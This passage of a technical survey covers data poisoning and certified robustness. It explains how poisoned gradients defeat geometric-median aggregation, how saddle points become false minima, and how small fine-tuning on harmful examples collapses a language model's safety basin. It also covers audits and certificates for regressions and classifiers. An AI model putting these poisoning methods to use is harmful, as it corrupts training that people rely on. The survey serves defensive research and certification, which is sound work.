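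*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024), a follow-up by one of the co-authors, studies linear and logistic regression when all honest data come from one distribution, so its result does not rely on disagreement between users. The developer combines the gradients with a geometric median, or with an average that caps the length of each gradient. The poisoner can make training stop at any chosen target if the number of parameters is at least 169 times the square of the ratio of honest to poisoned points. With 100 honest points for every poisoned one, that is about 1.7 million parameters.

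To attack the geometric median, the poisoner takes ordinary inputs and labels them as the target model would, so their gradients are zero at the target. The honest gradients there point in nearly random directions. After each is rescaled to length one, their average has length at most about 12/√d, which is too small to pull the geometric median away from the cluster of zeros. The geometric median has the same √d weakness when estimating a mean.

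At that ratio, the theorem also requires about 150 billion honest points. A variant covers smaller datasets but needs more poison, for example about 87 million poisoned points against a billion honest ones. Hoang's experiments suggest that much less poison can be enough in practice. In one linear regression, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 badly damaged a model that used a trimmed mean in each coordinate. Models of moderate size also did better in tests on images of digits and clothing when up to 1% of the data were poisoned. The defences in these experiments all worked one coordinate at a time, and Hoang did not test filtering.

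Ordinary least squares resists this attack better than the geometric median does. If 1% of the points carry the target's labels and have ordinary inputs, the minimum moves only 1% of the way to the target. That is still a long way if the target is distant, but the poisoned labels are then extreme and so easier for a filter to find. But a single poisoned point with an unrestricted input can move the least-squares minimum anywhere. Hoang leaves open whether the theorem extends to every robust way of combining gradients and whether it holds for neural networks.

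## What changes when the loss has many minima, as in neural networks?

When a loss has several minima, each one may barely move under attack while the lowest one switches from one place to another. Take one parameter and the loss

L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + aθ,

where a is the average of the data. At a = 0 there are two equally good minima, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, with a hill of height 1 between them. The curvature at each is 8, so a small a shifts each minimum by about a/8. Raising a from −0.01 to 0.01 moves each of them by 0.0025. It also changes which of them is lower. The global minimum lies near 1 while a is negative and near −1 once a is positive, so it jumps a distance of 2. An adversary needs a small-change budget of only 0.02 to cause this.

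Local stability also fails once a is large enough. As a rises to 1.54, the right-hand minimum moves to 0.58, whereas the first-order formula predicts 0.81. Above 1.54 that minimum disappears, and the only one left is near −1.15.

Gradient descent usually stops in the valley where it starts, so its result can be much more stable than the global minimum. As a rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the top of the hill moves from −0.0025 to 0.0025. If training starts at a random point between −1 and 1, the attack changes which valley it ends in for only 0.25% of starting points. But even without an adversary, retraining from a new random start moves the result by about 2 in half of cases. A test of stability should therefore use the same start and random choices for the clean and corrupted runs.

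Ties between minima make a learner fragile even to random changes. *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Rubinstein and Simma, 2010) studies a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors from a finite list. If one classifier is truly best, the chance that swapping a single random example changes the choice falls exponentially with the sample size m. If several tie for best, it falls only as 1/√m. The simplest case is a learner that always predicts the more common of two labels. With 10,000 examples and evenly split labels, a random swap changes the prediction about 0.4% of the time. If 60% of labels are positive, the chance is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

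Ties also help an adversary. If two labels are equally likely, one typically leads by about 100 in a sample of 10,000, so flipping about 50 labels can change which one leads. With a 60–40 split, the adversary has to flip about 1,000.

### Many settings for one model

In a neural network, many different parameter settings give the same model. For example, a hidden unit might multiply its input x by w, replace negative values with zero, and multiply the result by v. When x and w are positive, the output is wvx, so doubling w and halving v doesn't change it. If the correct output is x, the loss (wv − 1)² is zero along the whole curve wv = 1. The settings (w, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart but make identical predictions.

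Developers can also reorder the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, without affecting the output. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out another freedom in language models, where rotating two of the matrices in an attention layer together leaves their product unchanged. The paper also cites evidence that paths of low loss connect separate minima of large networks, so the solutions available to training may form a connected valley.

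The displacement between θ*(D) and θ*(D′) then reflects both real changes and relabelling. Taking the smallest distance between any setting equivalent to the old model and any setting equivalent to the new one solves this for reordered units, but not for rescaling. Suppose corruption changes the correct product wv from 1 to 1.1. The settings (w, 1/w) and (w, 1.1/w) are 0.1/w apart, which shrinks to zero as w grows, so the measured distance is zero even though the two models' outputs differ by 10%.

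Adding a penalty λ(w² + v²) avoids the problem by fixing the scale, making w and v equal at the minimum. With a very small λ, the corruption then moves the minimum by about 0.07. Reordering the hidden units still doesn't change the loss, so someone comparing two networks has to match their units first.

### Why a flat minimum can travel far

Many researchers look for flat minima in neural networks because small changes in the parameters hardly affect the loss there. But flatness does not keep a minimum in place when the training data is corrupted, since by the inverse-Hessian formula the minimum moves furthest in flat directions.

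The model's behaviour may change much less than its parameters. In least squares, if the outcomes change by η in root mean square, the predictions on the training inputs change by at most η in root mean square, however flat the loss is. For the line fitted to points at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, the attack that moved the slope by 1 and the one that moved the intercept by 0.1 both changed every prediction on the training points by 0.1.

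The two attacks have very different effects away from the training points. At x = 10, the change in slope alters the prediction by 10, while the change in intercept still alters it by 0.1. The slope's direction is flat only because the training inputs lie close together. The direction along the curve wv = 1 is flat because all settings on it give the same prediction for any positive input, so data with positive inputs, clean or corrupted, produce no gradient along it. A developer therefore has to know whether a flat direction would stay flat on other inputs before treating movement along it as harmless.

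Rescaling also makes flatness hard to interpret. At (w, v) = (1, 1), the loss (wv − 1)² has a curvature of 4 across the valley. At (10, 0.1), the model is the same but the curvature is about 200.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for flatness in the worst direction. It minimises

the maximum of L(θ + u) over all u of length at most ρ.

Finding the exact maximum takes a lot of computation, so each step of SAM moves a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original θ. This needs about twice as much computation as ordinary training. An alternative is to add random noise to the weights and minimise the average loss.

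A minimum can be extremely flat under random noise and still be very steep in some direction. Moving the parameters a distance ρ from a minimum in a random direction raises the loss by about ρ²/2 times the average curvature, while moving them the same distance in the worst direction raises it by about ρ²/2 times the largest curvature. Suppose one direction out of a million has a curvature of 100 and the rest have 0.0001. With ρ = 0.1, the worst change raises the loss by 0.5 and a typical random one raises it by 0.000001.

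Both methods keep the loss from rising much when the parameters move a given distance. Neither limits how far corrupted data can move the parameters, and both may increase that distance because they favour low curvature.

### Basins in language models

Chen and colleagues measured how changing the weights of language models affects their abilities. They added Gaussian noise of increasing size to every weight in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with seven to eight billion weights. At each noise level, they tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests.

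Scores stayed almost constant up to some noise size and then collapsed, a pattern the paper calls a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score remained perfect up to noise of 0.001 per weight. The mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to noise of 0.0015. The programming score was 0.88 without noise, 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins. A Qwen model with half a billion weights had no clear basin, and the basin of a model with 32 billion weights was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model.

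Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the most damaging change of a given length. Every ability they measured collapsed at the smallest length they tried. The basin therefore exists in most directions but not all.

They also prove a bound that holds in every direction, using a technique called randomised smoothing. If a developer adds Gaussian noise of size σ to each weight, the model's average score S becomes a smooth function of the weights. When those weights move by a distance r, a score of S can fall no lower than

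Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value lies below x. With σ = 0.003 and S = 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to one half at r = 0.004. Random noise of the same σ, spread over seven billion weights, has a total length of about 251. The distance at which the guarantee becomes weak is about 65,000 times shorter than a random movement that the model tolerates. Most of this gap is the factor √d that separates random from worst-case changes in high dimensions.

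Training on new data moves the weights in directions between these extremes. One round of fine-tuning (further training) on ordinary instructions moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by 3.14, and a short run on harmful examples moved them by 0.071. Both distances are far inside the basin for random noise but outside the region the guarantee covers. Along the direction set by ten steps on harmful examples, the model quickly became unsafe, while its knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed intact. The safety basin was also much narrower along the gradient from code with hidden security flaws than along the gradient from safe code. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor guide to harm unless one also knows the direction.

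The width of the safety basin is uncertain because the paper gives the size of noise it withstands as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in different places. The flat floor depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the probability that the model assigned to text, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. Within the basin, noise often changed the wording of a refusal without turning it into compliance.

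To see whether training can widen basins, they trained small language models of 127 million weights with an ordinary optimiser (AdamW), with SAM, and with random noise added to the weights. They then measured the loss on general text after moving the weights either at random or along the path of fine-tuning on program code.

| Training method | Loss before the move | After a random move of length 394 | After a move of length 3.9 towards code |
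|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 6.62 | 8.21 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 5.55 |
| Random weight noise | 3.11 | 3.52 | 5.18 |

Training with noise gave the best protection against both moves, though it slightly raised the initial loss. Chen and colleagues argue that the damage from random noise is an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning. The table doesn't support this at equal distances, because the move towards code did more damage than a random move 100 times as long. Since the fine-tuning data were clean, the experiment doesn't show how far corrupted data would have moved these models.

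### False minima

An adversary can also create a minimum where the clean loss has none. The easiest place is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. An example is

F(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4,

which has a saddle at (0, 0) and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Close to the saddle, the slope in the y direction is about −y, which carries gradient descent away from it. Suppose an adversary can change each gradient by up to 0.1. Wherever y is between −0.05 and 0.05, it can turn a slope of −y into +y, so that the saddle looks like the bottom of a bowl. Training stops there, a distance of 1 from any real minimum.

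*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies this attack in a system where many machines compute gradients and an adversary controls some of them. A robust average of the machines' gradients limits the error to some β, but the adversary can still choose any error up to β at every step. This adversary is therefore stronger than one who has to choose the corrupted data before training begins.

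Their defence adds random jumps. When the estimated gradient is close to zero, the algorithm moves to a random nearby point and runs gradient descent from there for a limited number of steps. If the parameters travel further than a set distance, the old point was a saddle or a false minimum, and training continues from the new one. If several jumps all fail to take the parameters that far, the algorithm returns the old point. The jumps must be larger than those that would escape an ordinary saddle. In the example, they must reach beyond about 0.1 in the y direction, where the adversary can no longer reverse the slope.

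Yin and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends at a point where the true gradient is at most 4β and no curvature is much below zero. The permitted negative curvature is proportional to β^(2/5), apart from a logarithmic factor, and grows slowly with the number of parameters. They didn't try to make the constants small. For a loss with one parameter whose curvature stays between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than θ does, the curvature guarantee is informative only when β is below about 10⁻¹³. They also show that no algorithm that uses only such gradients can guarantee a gradient below β/2 or a curvature above −√β/2.

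To do better, an algorithm needs a robust estimate of the curvature as well. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) obtains one under a fraction budget by robustly averaging the data points' Hessians, each treated as a long list of numbers, as earlier methods did with gradients. Its algorithm finds a point where the gradient is at most of order √ε and no curvature is below about −√ε. The constants depend on how much the clean gradients and Hessians vary, and the bounds do not grow with the number of parameters d.

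The method needs about d²/ε data points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With ε = 1%, that is 100 million for a thousand parameters and 10²⁰ for a billion. Li and colleagues give evidence that no efficient method can avoid the d² factor, so the guarantee is unattainable for large networks.

A point can have a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature but still be far from the clean minimum. In the double well, both minima meet these conditions. The guarantee limits the error only for problems where every such point is close to a best solution. Li and colleagues apply it to one such problem, recovering a low-rank matrix M = UUᵀ from linear measurements. They measure the error in M rather than U because many matrices U give the same M. If the uncorrupted measurements are exact and the corrupted fraction is small enough, their algorithm recovers M exactly.

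Corruption can destroy this favourable shape even without false data. Li and colleagues cite work on a related problem, filling in the missing entries of a matrix. The shape of the loss there depends partly on which entries are visible, and an adversary created bad local minima merely by revealing additional correct entries.

Extra parameters can stop the correct answer from being a minimum. *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA* (2026) examines how to separate a low-rank matrix from sparse corruption. When the model has more capacity than the true matrix needs, the correct answer becomes a saddle point, because the spare parameters can lower the loss by fitting the corruption. Simple descent methods still sometimes converge to the correct answer, and the paper leaves open why.

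For some problems, the minima do stay close to the truth. In phase retrieval, a signal x must be recovered from measurements that have lost their signs, so x and −x fit equally well. *Smoothed Robust Phase Retrieval* (2024) shows that, under some conditions and with high probability, every local minimum lies near x or −x. If a share p of the measurements is corrupted, the bound on the distance is proportional to p/(1 − p). This ratio is 0.11 for p = 10% and 0.43 for p = 30%.

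Another approach is to use a search that tends to miss false minima. *Stochastic global optimization of continuous functions via random walks on Grassmannians* (Gupta, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly picks a random low-dimensional plane through the current point and moves to the lowest point it can find on that plane. Such a plane almost never meets a narrow dip, so if poisoned data create a deep but very narrow minimum, the search will probably miss it. In 100 dimensions, for instance, a random ten-dimensional plane through the origin passes within 0.1 of a given point at distance 1 with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵.

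The method will also miss an equally narrow minimum that the adversary did not create. Gupta and colleagues state that it does not protect against poisoning in general, because an adversary might create a wide region of low loss instead. The speed of the search depends on a property of the loss, and they prove no lower bound on that property. They tested the method on arranging electric charges on a sphere, a problem with many local minima. In one case it stopped at a wrong minimum in 1.9% of 1,000 trials, compared with 6.8% for an earlier method. They did not test it on neural networks or poisoned data.

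### Stable predictions instead of stable parameters

Because the location of a network's minimum matters so little, researchers usually ask only that the trained model still perform well, wherever its parameters end up. One guarantee of this kind holds for a loss of any shape. Suppose corruption changes the average loss by at most t at every θ. Then the clean minimiser's corrupted loss is at most t above its clean loss. The corrupted minimiser's corrupted loss is no higher than that, and its clean loss is at most t above its corrupted loss. Its clean loss is therefore within 2t of the lowest possible. In the double well, the minimiser jumps by 2, but the original loss rises by only 0.02.

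Bansal, Kaplun and Barak use this argument for classification error in *For Self-Supervised Learning, Rationality Implies Generalization, Provably* (2020). Suppose the best classifier is wrong on 3% of the training points and someone flips 1% of the labels. That classifier now disagrees with at most 4% of the labels, so the classifier with the fewest errors on the corrupted labels also disagrees with at most 4% of them. Restoring the flipped labels adds at most 1%, so the chosen classifier is wrong on at most 5% of the clean labels. In general, flipping a share ε of the labels lowers accuracy on the clean training labels by at most 2ε. The proof does not require the flips to be random, so it also covers an adversary. An adversary can reach the limit by flipping half the labels on the points where a perfect classifier and a worse one disagree, as under nasty noise.

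The guarantee concerns an average over the training set, so it doesn't rule out concentrated damage. In the example with 3% errors and 1% flips, the old and new classifiers can disagree on up to 8% of the training points, and these could all belong to one topic.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to new inputs. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment in which an image classifier fitted 100% of its training labels, all of them random, but was only 10% accurate on new images, no better than guessing among ten classes. When a network can memorise this well, we can infer little about its other predictions from its fit to the training data.

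The argument also assumes that training finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which can be much harder after corruption. Suppose each input is a list of bits, and the label is 1 if the bits at certain hidden positions have an odd sum, and 0 otherwise. With clean labels, linear algebra quickly finds those positions. If a small constant share of the labels is wrong, no known efficient method predicts noticeably better than chance. The counting argument shows that a good classifier still exists, but training may not find it.

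Least squares limits how many individual predictions on the training set can be overturned by changing labels. Bansal and colleagues consider a linear classifier that gives each class a score and picks the highest. When labels change, the scores, taken together, change by no more than the labels do. Overturning a prediction whose top score leads by γ requires a minimum change in its scores, so flipping a share ε of the labels can overturn at most a share 4ε/γ² of such predictions. For ε = 1% and γ = 0.5, this is 16%. They describe the bound as pessimistic.

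This result suggests a way to limit what label flips can do to a neural network. A developer can train most of the network without labels and then fit only a simple classifier on top. An adversary who can change only labels can't affect the first stage, and the second stage has a convex loss, which has only one valley. Bansal and colleagues tested such systems by replacing 5% of the labels at random. Accuracy on the clean training labels fell by 0.07 to 2.08 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.10 to 3.13 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. An adversary could choose flips that do more damage than random replacements, and one who can alter the images could still poison the first stage.

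### Do influence estimates work in deep networks?

For a strongly convex loss, influence estimates should closely match the effect of retraining without an example. In deep networks, the evidence is mixed.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared influence estimates across several datasets and kinds of network. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended on the strength of the penalty on large weights and on which test example the researchers chose.

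The double well shows one way such a comparison can fail. An influence estimate covers only movement within one valley, but retraining from a new random start can end in the other valley, a distance of 2 away, even when the training data is unchanged. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) went back over the earlier experiments to look for the cause of the fragility and examined how researchers validate the estimates.

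*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers an explanation.

The paper finds that the estimates match retraining poorly in neural networks. They do closely approximate where the parameters would go if training continued from the finished model with less weight on the example and a penalty that kept both the parameters and the other predictions close to their current values. This involves only movement near one solution, so the result doesn't depend on which minimum retraining would reach.

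Influence estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much an adversary can change a network by corrupting the data before it trains from scratch. The network may move to a different minimum even when the estimate is small, and a large estimate may reflect movement along a flat direction that hardly changes the model's predictions. The estimates may be more useful for a short round of fine-tuning from a fixed starting point, where the parameters stay close to their initial values, but a developer would still have to retrain on the corrupted data to confirm them.

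## How can the worst case be measured or ruled out for a given model?

Any attack within the budget gives a lower bound on the worst-case displacement W. A certificate gives an upper bound, by proving that no such attack can move the minimum further. Only an exact method can close the gap between the two bounds. For the median of the ten measurements with η = 0.1, the attack on three middle values gives W ≥ 0.4, and the adversarial influence function gives W ≤ 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

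### Searching for the worst attack

The search for the worst attack is the two-level problem that poisoning researchers have used since 2012, with the adversary outside and training inside:

maximise ‖θ′ − θ*(D)‖ over all D′ within the budget of D, where θ′ minimises the training loss on D′.

Attackers often replace the distance with another goal, such as the model's error on a validation set (data held back from training).

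In least squares with altered outcomes, the minimiser is a linear function of the outcomes, so the operator norm gives W exactly. Most other cases are much harder, because testing a single candidate D′ means training a model, and the search over D′ can have many local maxima even if the training loss is convex. If the training loss has several minimisers, θ′ can also jump as D′ changes, which leaves the search without a gradient to follow.

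Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, handle the jumps by adding a little curvature to the inner loss and smoothing its corners. The minimiser then varies continuously with the data, so the search can follow gradients. Both modifications shrink as the search proceeds. Solla and Royset tested this on a regression with 50 features and 100 training points, where the adversary could alter every outcome to raise the validation error.

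The attack raised that error from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the version of the algorithm, while the best of 2,000 random attacks raised it to only 11.3. The fastest version took about three seconds. The paper gives the size of the allowed change as 3% of the outcomes' magnitude, but the limit applies to the sum of squares, so the changes could be about 17% as large as the outcomes. The convergence theorems guarantee only that the algorithm approaches a point where small adjustments to the attack no longer help, so the true worst-case error could be higher.

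### Auditing a regression

Auditing a regression means finding the smallest number of records whose removal reverses the sign of a coefficient. Deleting fewer records than that cannot reverse the sign. Broderick and colleagues' influence scores quickly find a subset that reverses it, but they cannot rule out a smaller one.

Some researchers have overlooked this difference. A study of incarceration in the American South reported that overturning its result would take at least 19% of the data, but *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) found a subset of less than 6% that was enough. For a study of democracy and economic growth, the reported figure was 5%, and Freund and Hopkins found a subset of about 3%.

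An exact audit is easy when a regression only compares a treated group with an untreated one. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, so an adversary with a fixed number of deletions lowers it most by deleting the treated records with the highest outcomes and the untreated records with the lowest. The audit then only has to search over how many deletions to make in each group. Freund and Hopkins' greedy method for this case handles millions of records, and it solved all seven microcredit trials exactly.

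With more coefficients, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, simplify the problem by allowing fractional deletions. Give each record a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and let rᵢ be its residual when the coefficient of interest is zero. The weighted fit has a zero coefficient if

Σ wᵢrᵢxᵢ = 0.

Once the other d − 1 coefficients are fixed, the residuals are fixed too, and finding the most total weight that can be kept is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The search is therefore over d − 1 numbers instead of all subsets of n records. Moitra and Rohatgi's exact algorithm takes time n^O(d³). An approximate algorithm divides the space of coefficients into about nᵈ regions in which most residuals barely change, and solves a linear program in each.

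They used variants of their approximate methods on data on 506 Boston neighbourhoods. In a regression of house prices on large-lot zoning and the crime rate, a greedy search had to remove 90% of the neighbourhoods to eliminate the effect of zoning, while their method had to remove only 27%. These were exactly the neighbourhoods with any large-lot zoning, so the remaining data contain no information about its effect. Greedy search missed them because each had little influence on its own. The certificate for this regression was 8%, so the smallest share that must be removed to eliminate the effect is between 8% and 27%.

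These methods become too slow beyond two or three coefficients. Freund and Hopkins instead gave the whole problem to a commercial mixed-integer solver, which combines yes-or-no choices (keep or delete each record) with continuous variables. It was good at finding small subsets, but even for 1,000 simulated records with four coefficients it could not prove that any deletions were needed. A method based on eigenvalues proved that at least 10% of those records had to be deleted, but it gave no improvement on real data.

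Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, obtained useful certificates for much larger regressions by bounding the error in the first-order estimate. If T is the set of deleted records, the coefficients move by exactly

(H − H_T)⁻¹g_T (up to sign),

where g_T is the sum of rᵢxᵢ over the deleted records, rᵢ is now the ordinary residual, H is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all records, and H_T is the part of that sum from T. Replacing the inverse with H⁻¹ gives the first-order estimate, and sorting the records by influence finds its largest value. After rescaling the inputs so that H is the identity matrix, the remaining error is at most

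‖H_T‖ · ‖g_T‖ / (1 − ‖H_T‖).

For example, if no set of k records supplies more than 5% of the curvature in any direction, the error is at most 5.3% of the length of g_T. The certificate then requires only upper bounds on ‖H_T‖ and ‖g_T‖ that hold for every set of k records.

This fails when a regression includes a categorical variable such as country. Deleting every record from a small country removes all the curvature for that country's coefficient, so ‖H_T‖ reaches 1 and the bound becomes infinite. Rubinstein and Hopkins' second algorithm, OHARE, therefore handles categorical variables separately. The table gives some of its results.

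| Regression | Records | Coefficients | Smallest reversing subset found | Certified minimum | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy and reported growth | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 | 25 s |
| Cash payments, better-off neighbours, period 8 | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 6 s |
| Cash payments, poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 | 29 s |
| Medicaid, health not poor | 23,361 | 18 | 149 | 40 | 9 min 10 s |

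The audit is exact only in the row for better-off neighbours. In the other three rows, the best known attack uses three to four times as many records as the certificate rules out. The certificates hold for any dataset, but each covers a single coefficient, not the whole parameter vector. The method stores several n × n matrices, so memory limits it to about 30,000 records on one machine.

### A hardness result that lost its premise

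Moitra and Rohatgi also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can perform every exact audit in time n^o(d), where the exponent grows more slowly than d. The hypothesis states that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. Freund and Hopkins, as well as Rubinstein and Hopkins, cite the theorem as evidence that some of the difficulty is unavoidable.

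The hypothesis turned out to be false. OpenAI released a faster algorithm for 3SAT on 26 October 2026 and Anthropic released another later that month, according to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*. Moitra and Rohatgi's proof is still valid, but it no longer rules anything out because its premise is false.

The refutation doesn't provide a faster audit, though. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time for 3SAT as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), which is only slightly better than exponential. It also shows that many of the old lower bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990.

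Exact audits are also NP-hard when the number of coefficients is unlimited. Moitra and Rohatgi's proof starts from linear equations v·λ = c that have no common solution. It turns each equation into a record with inputs (c, v) and outcome c, so the coefficients (1, 0, …, 0) fit every record perfectly. After some records are deleted, a perfect fit with a zero first coefficient exists only if some λ solves all the remaining equations. The smallest deletion that allows such a fit therefore leaves the largest solvable set of equations, which is NP-hard to find.

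The more specific n^o(d) bound might be recoverable. Molter discusses the k×k Clique Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm can solve the clique problem, finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points, in n^o(k) time. Moitra and Rohatgi took their bound from a 2009 theorem about systems of equations. If the proof of that theorem starts from the clique problem and uses a number of unknowns proportional to k, the hypothesis restores the bound. Either way, the bound applied only to exact audits, and Moitra and Rohatgi point out that it rarely matters in practice whether overturning a result takes 1% or 2% of the data.

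### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also design the training procedure so that a certificate is easy to compute. One way is to divide the training data into 101 parts, train a model on each, and combine their predictions by vote. A hash of each record's contents determines which part it goes in, so adding or deleting a record affects only one model.

Suppose 70 models label a picture "dog" and 31 label it "cat". An adversary who adds or deletes 19 records can change at most 19 votes, which leaves "dog" ahead by 51 to 50. With 20 records, the adversary could put "cat" ahead. Replacing a record counts as a deletion plus an addition and can affect two models, so the certificate covers nine replacements.

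This is the same counting argument as for the median of means. It assumes that a single bad record can make a model vote any way the adversary likes, so it works for any kind of model, including large neural networks. It certifies individual predictions but does not bound where the parameters of the 101 models end up. It also does not protect against an adversary with a small-change budget, who can affect every model by altering every record slightly.

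If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training all 101 models takes about as long as training one model on everything. But each model is trained on only about 1% of the data and will usually be less accurate. With 50,000 records, the 19 certified additions or deletions are 0.04% of the dataset. With more parts, the adversary would have more votes to overturn, but the models would be weaker and the majorities narrower.

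### Noise that the learner adds

A learner can use random noise as a defence, even though Gaussian noise is a poor model of an adversary. The adversary must choose its changes before the learner draws the noise, so it cannot align the changes with the noise. If the noise is large enough, training has almost the same range of likely outcomes with or without the attack.

Randomised smoothing over labels is one example. The learner flips each training label with probability 0.4, trains a classifier and records its prediction for a given input. It repeats this many times and outputs the most common prediction. If the adversary flips one label beforehand, the learner trains on the original label with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. The probability of any outcome can therefore rise by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

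Suppose the classifier predicts "spam" in 99% of runs on the clean data. After r adversarial flips, the probability of a different prediction is at most 0.01 × 1.5ʳ. This bound stays below one half for up to 9 flips, so "spam" remains the most common prediction. Comparing the full distributions of the noisy labels gives a tighter bound, which extends the certificate to about 30 flips.

If the outcomes are numerical, the learner can add Gaussian noise of size σ to them. Chen and colleagues' formula for noisy weights then applies, with r equal to η√n, the total length of the adversary's changes. A prediction that occurs in 99% of runs remains the majority prediction as long as η√n is below 2.33σ. With 10,000 points and σ = 1, the certificate covers changes of only 0.023 per point, because the adversary can coordinate its changes across points and random noise isn't coordinated.

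Smoothing requires retraining the model many times on deliberately damaged data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes smoothing's guarantees as limited to linear and kernel models, which take relatively little compute to retrain. The guarantees apply to a model's predictions, not its parameters.

Differential privacy generalises the factor of 1.5. A training method is differentially private with parameter c if replacing any one record raises the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most eᶜ. Replacing k records then raises it by a factor of at most eᵏᶜ, which is called the group bound. Researchers developed differential privacy to hide whether any individual's record was in the data, but it also limits how much an adversary can change the outcome by corrupting records.

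For example, suppose a learner averages 10,000 readings between 0 and 10. Replacing one reading moves the mean by at most 0.001. If the learner adds noise from a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) with scale 0.01, then c = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. On clean data, the published value misses the mean by more than 0.03 about 5% of the time. The probability of missing the original mean by more than 0.03 is at most 13.5% after ten replacements and at most 50% after 23. At about 30 replacements, the group bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

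In this example, the limited range alone keeps the mean within 0.03 of its original value after 30 replacements. The noise extends the protection to anything someone later computes from the estimate, including a yes-or-no decision that would otherwise flip when the estimate crosses a threshold.

To apply this to neural networks, developers cap the length of each example's gradient and add noise at every training step. This works for large models, but the noise lowers accuracy, and the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records. If c = 1 and a prediction fails 1% of the time on clean data, the guarantee covers only three replaced records.

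### Following every possible training run

Interval methods certify ordinary training without changing it. They start from the known initial parameters and, after each training step, compute a range for each parameter that is guaranteed to contain its value under any permitted corruption. The final ranges bound the trained parameters, and propagating them through the model bounds its predictions.

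The difficulty is that the ranges can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose gradient descent estimates the mean of the ten measurements with a step size of 0.1, and the adversary can put the mean anywhere between 4.9 and 5.1. Each step computes

θ_new = θ − 0.1(θ − mean).

The true range of θ is just under 0.2 wide after 50 steps. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of θ as unrelated, so it multiplies the width by 1.1 at each step instead of 0.9 and gives a range 23 wide after 50 steps. Better methods track some of these connections but require more computation.

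*Exact Certification* (February 2026) avoids the problem by writing the whole training run as a single mixed-integer problem. A yes-or-no variable for each record states whether the adversary has changed it, and a constraint limits how many can be "yes". Further equations describe every training step and the final test. Where a function has a corner, another yes-or-no variable selects the side. For example, a ReLU outputs z = max(0, u). If u is known to lie between −3 and 3, the constraints

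z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ 3a, z ≤ u + 3(1 − a)

force z = u when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0.

The solver repeatedly splits the problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain the best attack. At any time, its best solution so far is a working attack, and its upper bound is a valid certificate. When the attack's objective value equals the upper bound, the answer is exact. The experiments used test error or training loss as the objective, but it could also be the distance between the clean and poisoned parameters.

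The formulation covers neural networks, but all the experiments used a single linear layer. The datasets had between 80 and 320 training points and at most ten features, and the solver had an hour on eight processor threads for each problem. On a two-class dataset of 100 points, it found the provably worst attack for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it still gave a valid certificate but could not prove that its attack was the worst. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose six. On the same small datasets, earlier interval-type methods could not guarantee that even one test prediction would be correct.

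In one experiment, the adversary could alter 50 of the 320 outcomes in a diabetes dataset by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss oscillate, so training never reached the minimum. A bound on how far the minimum moves would not have ruled this out.

The certificates apply to one random seed and one fixed order of the training data. A developer who retrains with a different seed needs a new certificate.

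### Flipped labels and linear classifiers

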